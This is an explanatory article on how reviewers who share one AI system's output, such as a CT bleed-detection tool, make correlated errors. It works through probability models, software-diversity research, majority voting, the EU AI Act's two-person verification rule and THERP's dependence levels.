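# Correlated human errors when reviewers rely on the same AI system's outputs

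## What a second reviewer is supposed to add

Correlated human errors are mistakes that two or more people make on the same case more often than they would if their errors were independent. They matter wherever an organisation relies on a second check. Hospitals ask a second nurse to verify an infusion, and chemical plants ask a second operator to verify a drum before its contents go into a reactor, because they expect that two people will seldom make the same mistake. That expectation is harder to defend when both people work from the output of one AI system, because an error in the output reaches both.

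*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, presents a hospital scenario in which an AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the highlights and makes the diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits such decisions. To extend the scenario, suppose the tool outlines a bright patch that is really a harmless calcification. The radiologist opens the scan with the patch already outlined and reports a bleed. The senior radiologist sees the same scan with the same outline and agrees. The hospital's records now show that two qualified people agreed on the finding. The value of the second signature depends on how the senior radiologist handles a wrong outline, which the records don't show.

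Both doctors are reviewers, which here means people who check a case or proposed decision and can accept or reject it. The outline is a shared AI output, meaning a recommendation, score, mark or text that one AI system produces and two or more reviewers see before they decide.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at tasks, starts from the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. When analysts have counts, they estimate the HEP by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities. The task must be defined narrowly because missing a bleed and reporting one that isn't there are different failures, and a radiologist may be prone to only one of them.

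Take missed bleeds, and let each of two reviewers miss 10% of them. Out of 1,000 scans with a bleed, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer misses 10% of those 100, then 10 scans get past both, or 1% of the total. That 1% is the joint error probability, the probability that all the reviewers err on the same case. The general rule is:

P(both err) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first has erred)

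The last factor is the conditional error probability. The rule always holds, but multiplying 10% by 10% is correct only if the second reviewer's miss rate is the same on the 100 scans the first reviewer missed as on the others. Statisticians call such errors independent. Independence is a demanding condition because knowing that the first reviewer missed a scan must give no information about whether the second will miss it. Putting the reviewers in separate rooms and forbidding them to talk does not guarantee independence.

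The reviewers' errors are dependent when the conditional error probability differs from the second reviewer's overall error probability, and the dependence is positive when the conditional probability is higher. If the second reviewer misses half of the 100 scans that the first one missed, 50 get past both, and the joint error probability is 5%, five times the figure under independence. (The correlation coefficient between the two reviewers' errors, which is 0 under independence and 1 when they always err together, is then about 0.44.) If the second reviewer misses all 100, the second check catches nothing. Analysts often grade dependence in five levels, from zero to complete. Dependence can also be negative, for instance when the second reviewer has learned to look for exactly what the first tends to overlook.

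In all of these versions, each reviewer alone misses 10% of bleeds. A hospital that tests its radiologists one at a time will therefore get the same results whether the second reviewer catches nine in ten of the bleeds the first one missed or none of them.

The calculation also assumes that one correct reviewer is enough to stop the error. If the senior radiologist can overrule the junior one without further discussion, patients face the senior's 10% error rate, however good the first check was.

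Reviewers who share an AI tool can miss the same errors more often than their individual miss rates predict, yet still let fewer errors through than they would without it. Suppose the tool cuts each reviewer's misses from 10% to 1.5%, and the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's remaining misses. Both then miss 0.75% of errors, compared with 1% for two independent, unaided reviewers. If the tool cut individual misses only to 4%, the same 50% repeat rate would leave 2% missed by both, twice the unaided figure.

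### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information, is the most familiar reason to expect trouble from a shared AI output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an older description of people using an automated result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes severe cases in which users favour the system's recommendation even with contradictory evidence in front of them.

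Errors from relying on an AI tool usually take one of two forms. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, as the radiologists did with the calcification. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem the tool did not flag. For example, a scan shows a real bleed, the tool outlines nothing, and the radiologist moves on. Omissions may be harder for a second reviewer to catch because there is no mark on the screen to check.

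One faulty system can mislead many people. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose accounting software (not an AI system) produced errors that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Users trusted the software despite substantial evidence that its figures were wrong, and accepted the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

Automation bias describes how one person uses one aid, so it doesn't by itself explain why two people's errors coincide. Two radiologists who rely too heavily on the same tool will make avoidable mistakes on the same patients, whereas if they used tools that failed on different scans, their mistakes would mostly fall on different patients. Agreeing with a wrong AI isn't always a sign of bias, either. A radiologist who studies the whole scan carefully may still mistake a calcification for blood, whether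 or not the AI has outlined it. People also resist automated aids. Sterz and colleagues found reports of operators who caught a system's errors and of others who overrode correct outputs, and they call the evidence on human oversight mixed.

### Three ways errors become linked

Reviewers' errors can coincide for three different reasons, and only one of them requires an AI.

Both reviewers may see the same AI-generated outline, score or draft text. If it is wrong, they start from the same error, even if neither knows the other exists. How strongly this correlates their errors depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how much more often reviewers err when it is.

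The two reviewers may also know of each other. The consultancy Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* distinguishes an independent double check, in which two people verify something without sharing information, from a primed one, in which the first person includes the answer in the request, as in "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" Each person can also look less closely simply because the other is there. The first assumes that the second will catch anything serious, and the second assumes that the first has done the job properly. The consultancy tells of a site that had gone up to seven checks of the same item, all performed together, before anyone concluded that there must be another way.

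Written procedures are a poor guide to how often checks are independent. The consultancy Human Reliability summarises an observational study of children in hospital by Westbrook and colleagues (2021). Nurses complied with mandatory double-checking over 90% of the time, but only 1% of medication administrations had a truly independent double check. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the consultancy used a language model to help summarise research for its article and an earlier version contained an invented reference, but the gap between them is too wide for a small inaccuracy to matter.

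Finally, some cases are hard for everyone. Case difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer errs on a given case, and its variation between cases is enough to make errors coincide. Suppose half of the scans with a bleed are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. The average is again 10%. Two reviewers who use no AI and never communicate will both miss 0.04% of the easy scans and 3.24% of the hard ones, or 1.64% overall. That is nearly two-thirds more than the 1% given by multiplying their average miss rates.

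When two radiologists miss the same bleed, the hospital cannot tell from the miss alone why both missed it. The AI tool may have failed to outline the bleed, the senior radiologist may have read the junior's report first, or the bleed may have been so faint that most radiologists would usually miss it. To attribute joint errors to a shared AI output, a study has to prevent reviewers from seeing each other's verdicts and compare how often they err together on the same cases with and without the output.

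Comparing cases the AI got wrong with cases it got right is not an adequate substitute for a comparison with unaided reviewers. A blurred scan can mislead both the software and radiologists, so the AI may well err on cases where unaided reviewers would also have erred together. A study that attributes all those joint errors to the AI will overstate its effect.

### A legal rule that relies on two people

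The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and its fifth paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, adds a two-person check for one group of these systems. The deployer, the organisation using the system, may not act or decide based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

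The paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification systems, where the law permits their use. These are the systems in point 1(a) of the Act's Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. Such a system typically compares a face or voice with a reference database without the person's active involvement. Examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page include matching stadium camera footage against a database after an incident and identifying a burglary suspect from a private security camera. The rule does not cover one-to-one verification, which only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, or unlocking a phone. It also does not cover the two radiologists, because their tool does not identify people.

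The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate. Several of the European Commission's examples of remote identification are criminal investigations, including the burglary suspect and a search for a terrorist living undercover. The exception could therefore remove the second person from some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm, depending on what legislators decide is disproportionate.

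The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market or in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

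The wording suggests that "separately" does not bar both people from seeing the same AI match. They must verify the system's identification, and the natural way to do that is to look at it. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports this reading. Under the recital, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may include the person operating the system, who will ordinarily have seen the match, and it could be sufficient for the system's logs to record their separate verifications. On this reading, "separately" means that each person must do their own verification. One person cannot sign for both, and two colleagues glancing at a screen together would probably not qualify.

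The rule's purpose may support a stricter reading. The recital presents the second person as enhanced oversight, and Article 14 elsewhere names automation bias as something overseers must be enabled to remain aware of. If the system's suggestion has already steered both people, the second adds little protection against a false match. A deployer could avoid this by giving each person the camera image and several candidate photographs, unranked and without scores, and comparing their choices with the system's match afterwards. But neither the article nor the recital mentions such a procedure, and a court would have to read a great deal into one adverb to require it.

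The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point with authority. The draft also announces further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amended Act lists Articles 8 to 15 among the subjects that the Commission's guidelines are to cover. In the meantime, a deployer preparing for 2027 could plan to have two trained people look, one after the other, at the same camera image beside the same suggested face, and to log both confirmations. The deployer could reasonably argue that this complies, even if the second person almost always repeats the first one's mistakes.

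## How a shared input links two reviewers' errors: the probability model

When two people check the same AI output, the value of the second check depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often a reviewer errs when the AI is wrong, and how often a reviewer errs when the AI is right. These three rates are enough to make a first estimate of how often both reviewers will err on the same case.

### Splitting the cases by whether the AI is right

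Take the head scans again, and consider only those that contain a bleed, so that the only possible error is to miss it. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is wrong, meaning that it does not outline the bleed. Let *a* be the probability that a reviewer misses the bleed when the AI is wrong, and *b* the probability that a reviewer misses it when the AI is right. A reviewer's overall error probability, *p*, is the weighted average of the two:

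p = qa + (1 − q)b

To add a second reviewer, the model assumes that the AI output is the only thing linking the two. Among the scans where the AI is wrong, a miss by the first reviewer gives no information about whether the second will miss too, and the same holds among the scans where the AI is right. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It would suit two radiologists of similar skill who work in separate rooms and never see each other's reports, if all the scans in each group were equally hard. Under that assumption:

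P(both err) = qa² + (1 − q)b²

If the errors were independent across all scans, the joint error probability would be p². The difference between the two is the covariance of the reviewers' errors, and it simplifies to:

qa² + (1 − q)b² − p² = q(1 − q)(a − b)²

A square is never negative, so in this model two reviewers who respond to the AI in the same way err together at least as often as they would if their errors were independent. The two rates are equal only if the AI is always right, always wrong, or makes no difference to how often the reviewers err.

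Now suppose that the AI misses 5% of bleeds, and that each reviewer misses 60% of the bleeds it failed to outline and 2% of the ones it outlined. Out of 10,000 scans with a bleed, the AI misses 500. Each reviewer misses 300 of those and 190 of the other 9,500, a total of 490, or 4.9%. Both reviewers miss 180 of the 500 and about 4 of the 9,500. The joint error probability is 1.84%, compared with 0.24% if their errors were independent.

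The conditional error probability is 184 divided by 490, or 37.5%. It is far above 4.9% because the first reviewer's misses are concentrated where the AI failed. The AI fails on 5% of all scans but on 61% of the scans the first reviewer misses, and when it fails, the second reviewer also sees no outline.

Two reviewers who work without the AI, err independently, and each miss 10% of bleeds would each miss 1,000, compared with 490 for an aided reviewer. But only 100 bleeds, or 1%, would get past both of them. The AI therefore cuts each reviewer's misses by about half but nearly doubles the number of bleeds that both miss.

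With *a* and *b* fixed at these values, a single reviewer does better with the AI as long as the AI misses fewer than about 13.8% of bleeds, but the pair does better only if the AI misses fewer than about 2.7%. If the AI's miss rate is between those two figures, a hospital that tests its radiologists one at a time will see each one improve, even though the pair misses more bleeds than it would without the AI.

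The benefit of training also depends on which of the reviewers' habits a hospital improves. If training cut *b* from 2% to 0.1%, each reviewer's overall miss rate would fall from 4.9% to 3.1%, but the joint error probability would fall only from 1.84% to 1.80%. To bring it below the 1% joint error probability of unaided reviewers, *a* would have to fall from 60% to about 43%. Nearly all the joint errors come from cases where the AI is wrong, so how much the second check helps depends largely on how reviewers handle those cases.

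### Why more reviewers add little

For *n* reviewers who all see the same output, the probability that every one of them errs is qaⁿ + (1 − q)bⁿ. The second term soon becomes negligible as *n* grows, which leaves roughly qaⁿ. With *a* at 60%, each additional reviewer misses 60% of the errors that all the earlier reviewers missed. It takes four aided reviewers to do better than two independent unaided ones, and eight to do better than three.

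Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all AI errors as equally convincing. Some are easy to spot, such as an outline around the edge of the skull, while others would fool almost anyone. Suppose reviewers follow half of the AI's errors 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. The average is still 60%, so each reviewer's overall error probability stays at 4.9%. But the joint error probability for two reviewers rises to 2.45%, and the conditional error probability rises to 50%.

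| Number of reviewers | Unaided and independent | Shared AI, all its errors equally convincing | Shared AI, half its errors very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.84% | 2.45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.08% | 2.18% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.39% | 1.94% |

The values in the last column hardly fall after the second reviewer, because the first two reviewers catch most of the unconvincing errors and the convincing ones get past almost everybody. An organisation that knows only the average value of *a* can't tell which of the two right-hand columns applies to it.

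### Cases that are hard for everyone

So far the AI output has been the only link between the reviewers. Engineers worked out the more general mathematics in the 1980s while studying whether several computer programs could back each other up. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them in parallel and uses the majority answer. The method would be very reliable if the programs failed independently.

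Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally would not. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it, which later authors called the input's difficulty. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a given input is that difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, it comes to:

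P(both fail) = p² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are then tossed, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails makes the 60% condition more likely, which raises the chance that the other has landed tails too.

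The same formula applies to reviewers, with case difficulty in place of input difficulty. The *q*, *a*, *b* model is a special case with two levels of difficulty, *a* and *b*, and its covariance term is the variance between them. Letting the AI's errors vary in how convincing they are adds a third level, which is why this variation raised the joint error.

A low average error rate does not guarantee that the variance is small by comparison. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails only 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, roughly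 a hundred times as often. The same could happen to reviewers whose work is nearly all routine, if a small number of cases mislead most of them.

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the best-known experimental test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, then ran all the programs on a million randomly generated tests and checked their outputs against those of a separate, heavily tested program.

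Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the order of the points can differ. Common background at one university doesn't explain the pattern, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities. They thought it more likely that some parts of the problem were harder than others than that the specification was to blame,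 even though it was the one document everyone had worked from and so the nearest thing in the experiment to a shared AI output.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other problems. Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the resulting systems were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular organisation will get.

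The 1% joint error in the first example assumed that the unaided reviewers' errors were independent, which they are not if both reviewers find the same cases hard. Suppose again that each unaided reviewer misses 10% of bleeds, but that half the scans are so clear that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 20% of the rest. The two reviewers then both miss 2% of bleeds, slightly more than the 1.84% for the two who share an AI. Whether the shared AI makes the pair better or worse can therefore depend on how much case difficulty varied before the AI was introduced.

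### Using different methods on purpose

People who work separately can still find the same things difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. In the extended model, each input has a separate difficulty for each method. The probability that both programs fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between the two sets of difficulties. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If each method tends to succeed where the other fails, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

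For reviewers, the simplest version is to give the AI to only one of them. Suppose the aided reviewer misses 4.9% of bleeds, as before, while the other works without the AI, misses 10%, and does no worse on the scans where the AI fails. Together they miss 0.49%. That is about half the rate for two independent unaided reviewers and roughly a quarter of the rate for two who share the AI, even though the unaided reviewer misses about twice as many bleeds as the aided one. The advantage depends heavily on the last condition, and it shrinks if unaided radiologists also tend to miss bleeds on the scans where the AI fails.

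The reviewers could instead use different AI tools. Suppose each tool misses 5% of bleeds and each reviewer responds to the tool in the same way as before. If the two tools never miss the same bleed, the reviewers' joint error probability is 0.16%, which is lower than if their errors were independent. If the tools fail independently, it is 0.24%. If each tool misses half of the bleeds that the other misses, it rises to 1%, no better than two independent reviewers with no AI.

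How much the tools overlap is hard to judge from outside. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a preprint about AI systems that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to one system that introduces flaws and another that looks for them. Ghanem argues that buying from two vendors does not guarantee independence, since their models may have learned from much the same public data, and cites measurements suggesting that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Ghanem also notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

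### Which cases the AI helps with

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also explains how a shared AI can make reviewers' errors less dependent. Without any AI, the radiologists in the earlier example each miss 2% of bleeds on easy scans and 18% on hard ones. Half the scans are of each kind, so both radiologists miss the same bleed in 1.64% of cases. An AI that lowered their miss rate on hard scans to 2% would make all scans equally difficult, so their errors would become independent and both would miss only 0.04% of bleeds. An AI that instead eliminated every miss on easy scans would lower each radiologist's error rate from 10% to 9%, but both would still miss 1.62% of bleeds. The second radiologist would then miss 18% of the bleeds the first one missed, up from 16.4% without the AI.

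Software engineers face a similar choice when they test several versions of a program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable but the set of versions less diverse.

Real AI tools also fail more often on some kinds of case than on others, and reviewers rely on them more for some kinds than others. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model that allows for both. The model covers a single human reader using software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer.

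Strigini and colleagues began with the tool's intended use, in which the reader examines the images alone before looking at the marks. If readers follow this procedure, a suspicious feature escapes notice only if the reader and the tool both miss it. But the researchers saw no guarantee that readers would follow it, or that they would judge a feature the same way whether they or the software had found it. They therefore preferred a model in which the tool's output can affect everything the reader does. Within each class of cases, this model is the formula p = qa + (1 − q)b, with *q*, *a* and *b* taking the values for that class.

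Their worked example covers patients who have cancer and uses invented numbers that they describe as realistic. On easy cases, the tool fails 7% of the time, and readers miss 18% of cancers when it fails and 14% when it succeeds. On difficult cases, the tool fails 41% of the time, and readers miss 90% of cancers when it fails and 40% when it succeeds. If there are nine easy cases for every difficult one, a reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall.

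Strigini and colleagues then compare improving the tool on difficult cases with improving it on easy ones. Cutting its failures on difficult cases to a tenth lowers the reader's miss rate to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cases lowers it only to 18.7%, even though nine cases in ten are easy, because readers do nearly as well on easy cases without the tool's help.

They modelled one reader and named pairs of readers with a shared tool as a possible next step. Their numbers can be carried over to a pair if the two readers are independent once the class of case and the tool's success or failure are fixed:

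| Version of the tool | One reader misses | Both readers miss | Second reader repeats the first one's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 6.1% | 32% |
| Tenth of the failures on easy cases | 18.7% | 6.0% | 32% |
| Tenth of the failures on difficult cases | 17.1% | 3.7% | 22% |

Improving the tool on difficult cases lowers a single reader's misses by about a tenth and the pair's joint misses by almost two-fifths. A trial that measured only individual readers would therefore badly understate the benefit to the pair, or the harm if the tool became worse on those cases.

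These predictions assume that *a* and *b* stay fixed when the tool changes, but both may change if people respond to it differently. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive as a tool becomes more reliable, which would raise *a* as *q* fell. They thought this less likely in cancer screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer and the tool seldom misses one, so readers may not see enough misses to notice that the rate has changed. Because cancer is so rare, researchers running trials include a far higher share of cancers than a clinic would see in order to get results in a reasonable time, and that may also change how readers behave.

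A large gap between *a* and *b* may reflect hard cases rather than the AI's influence, as when a blurred scan misleads both software and radiologists. Strigini and colleagues point out that this can happen even within a class of cases that looks uniform. If the tool had no influence on readers, their rate of joint errors would exceed the rate expected under independence by more than q(1 − q)(a − b)², because difficulty would also vary among the cases the tool gets right and among those it gets wrong. Switching the tool off would not remove this excess.

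### When the majority decides

In the model so far, one correct reviewer is enough to stop an error, but many panels decide by majority. The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) states its modern form: if each adviser is right more often than chance and their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

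When reviewers share an AI output, a majority of five can err more often than a majority of three, even if every reviewer is right 95.1% of the time. This happens in any yes-or-no decision with the original numbers, where the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, *a* is 60% and *b* is 2%. The majority of three errs on 3.35% of cases and the majority of five on 3.42%. For independent reviewers with the same individual error rate of 4.9%, those figures would be 0.70% and 0.11%.

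As the shared-AI panel grows, its error rate rises towards 5%, slightly worse than a single reviewer's. When the AI is wrong, a typical reviewer is more likely than not to follow it, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer. If *a* were below 50% on every AI error, a large enough panel would nearly always overrule the AI's errors. An average below 50% would not be enough. If reviewers follow half of the AI's errors 95% of the time and almost never follow the rest, the average is under 50%, but a large majority of reviewers will still be wrong on 2.5% of all cases.

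Eckhardt and Lee had found the same limit for systems in which several versions of a program vote. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all versions would fail, plus half the share on which exactly half would. In one of their hypothetical examples, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added.

When voters' errors are correlated, it can be worth including a less accurate voter who errs on different cases. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. They modelled correlation by treating one person as an opinion leader whom the other decision-makers follow to varying degrees. When people's decisions were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with the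 AI's, the procedure could beat a majority vote of three people even if the AI was less accurate than the people. This requires the first person to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that the reviewers are right. Sasahara and colleagues note that advisers who make similar errors will be unanimously wrong more often than independence predicts, and that a unanimous panel looks the same to an observer whether it is right or wrong. In the yes-or-no example, when two reviewers who share the AI agree, they are wrong 2.0% of the time. If their errors were independent, each reviewer's 4.9% error rate would make that figure 0.26%.

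## The handbook method for estimating linked human errors (THERP)

Few organisations have measured the three rates in the shared-input model, *q*, *a* and *b*. Nuclear risk analysts had similarly little data when they tried to estimate how often two linked human errors would disable a reactor's safety equipment. They devised a scale of five dependence levels, which forms part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Most later treatments of dependence derive from this scale.

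THERP grew out of work at Sandia, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, where Swain (1963) described an early approach in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, then included human errors in a full risk assessment of American nuclear plants. Swain (1978) reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that, by September 1978, work on a handbook to expand those analyses had been under way for two years.

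The handbook has two editions. The first, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), is a draft issued for interim use and comment. The final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, dates from August 1983, according to Minogue's *Research Information Letter No. 140*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo. The guidance and worked examples below come from the 1980 draft, while the formal definition and the five equations come from the 1983 edition, as later papers reproduce them.

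### Why analysts could not simply multiply

Risk analysts estimate how likely a safety system is to fail by combining the failure probabilities of its parts, and WASH-1400 treated human errors as another kind of part failure. In one case, an operator might forget to reopen a valve after a monthly flush of the pipes that carry emergency cooling water. That mistake, or any one of three mechanical failures, would leave a line without enough water. Someone else was supposed to inspect the valve's switch afterwards, so the analysts needed the probability that the operator would forget and the inspection would fail. WASH-1400 used a single rough figure for the inspection, chosen to allow for the link between the two people.

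Swain and Guttmann use a pair of valves to show how analysts can underestimate risk by ignoring such links. An operator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open each valve. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both stay shut. But if the operator treats the valves as a unit, so that forgetting one means forgetting the other, the chance is 1 in 100.

### The five equations

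The final edition of the handbook defines two tasks as dependent when success or failure on one influences the probability of failing at the other, whether one person performs both or two people do. Whaley and Kelly (2012) quote this definition in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper about a later method. They add that THERP applies it to small steps, such as pressing a button or turning a switch, and treats dependence between them as normal, so an analyst who wants to assume independence has to justify it.

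To use the method, the analyst estimates *p*, the second action's own error probability, meaning the probability of error if nothing else affected it. The analyst then picks a dependence level, and the equation for that level gives the probability that the second action fails when the first has failed:

| Dependence level | Conditional error probability | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
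| Zero | p | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0975 | 0.0595 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.186 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two people each err 5% of the time, the probability that both err is 0.25% at zero dependence, 0.49% at low, 0.93% at moderate, 2.6% at high and 5% at complete.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five equations are versions of one formula. With *w* as the weight given to complete dependence, it reads:

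P(second errs, given that the first has erred) = w + (1 − w)p

The weight is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. With high dependence, it is as if the second person were certain to err in half of the cases where the first person errs, and erred at the usual rate in the other half.

When *p* is small, the term (1 − w)p nearly vanishes and the result is close to *w*, so the analyst's choice of dependence level matters far more than a careful estimate of *p*. For example, if a plant retrains its inspectors and cuts their own error probability from 5% to 0.1%, the share of the operators' errors they miss would fall by the same amount at zero dependence. At high dependence, it would fall only from 52.5% to just over 50%.

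Swain and Guttmann preferred a scale on which the conditional probability hardly depends on *p*. They had also considered a logarithmic scale, on which the conditional probability shrinks along with *p*. For two errors with a probability of 0.003 each, their general figure for a slip in a routine task, low dependence on the logarithmic scale gave a conditional probability of 0.013 and a joint probability of about 4 in 100,000. They thought this was so small that analysts would often underestimate the influence of human error.

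The new scale also replaced the one in WASH-1400, which used geometric means. If two errors each have a 1% probability, the probability of both is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if they always occur together. The old estimate for moderate dependence was the geometric mean of those two figures, 0.1%, while the new equation gives 0.15%. For high dependence, the estimate rose from 0.32% to 0.51%.

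None of this explains why the weight for low dependence is 1/20 rather than, say, 1/10. Swain and Guttmann chose points that would give believable answers over the usual range of error probabilities in nuclear plants. Yang and Park say the weights had no documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Swain and Guttmann were open about how much of their work rested on judgement. "We hope that others will verify our speculations," they wrote of the models and error probabilities in the draft.

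### Choosing a level

If an organisation knows how often the second person repeats the first one's errors, Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to use that figure instead of the equations. Without such data, the analyst has to choose a level of dependence. They thought zero and complete dependence were fairly easy to recognise, but offered no set rules for telling low, moderate and high apart.

As general guidance, the handbook says that dependence is greater when two tasks are closer in time or space, or more closely related in function. Between people, it increases with similarity in status, training, responsibility and many social and psychological factors. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher one, and should reconsider if the estimated probability that a worker errs and a checker misses the error is extremely low.

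The level of dependence can also differ between kinds of error in the same pair of tasks. Some control rooms have paired switches that an operator turns at the same time, one with each hand. An operator who forgets one will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete for omissions. Dependence would normally also be complete for turning the switches the wrong way if both turn clockwise to open their valves, but probably not if one turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The level depends on which items the operator thinks of as belonging together, and Swain and Guttmann regretted that they had no detailed guidelines to give on this.

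Swain and Guttmann's longest illustration is a tax return. A taxpayer gives a firm a record of expenses that is wrong but believable, and the firm cannot check it and repeats the error, so dependence is complete. If the taxpayer also fills in a return separately, Swain and Guttmann would assume zero dependence between that return and the firm's for mistakes in arithmetic and interpretation.

The handbook's next example is a taxpayer who works without help and checks the sums afterwards. If the taxpayer adds each column from the top down, exactly as before, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up reduces it to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. If the taxpayer waits a day and redoes the calculations without looking at the earlier ones, the arithmetic can count as independent. But the taxpayer will probably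 read an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way the next day, so dependence for that kind of mistake remains high or complete.

The guidance does not mention a shared source of information as a separate factor, but the firm with the false expenses has that problem. Two radiologists who read a scan with the same AI outlines are in a better position because they can check the outlines against the scan. Following the tax example, an analyst could assign them a high level of dependence for bleeds the tool failed to outline and a low level for mistakes unrelated to the tool, such as typing the wrong side of the head into the report.

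Swain and Guttmann also work through a case without using the five levels. A technician uses one set of test equipment to check the calibration of three setpoints, the readings at which instruments are meant to trigger. If the errors were independent, with even a 1% chance of miscalibrating each setpoint, the technician would get all three wrong only once in a million times. But the technician also has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which makes a correctly calibrated setpoint look wrong.

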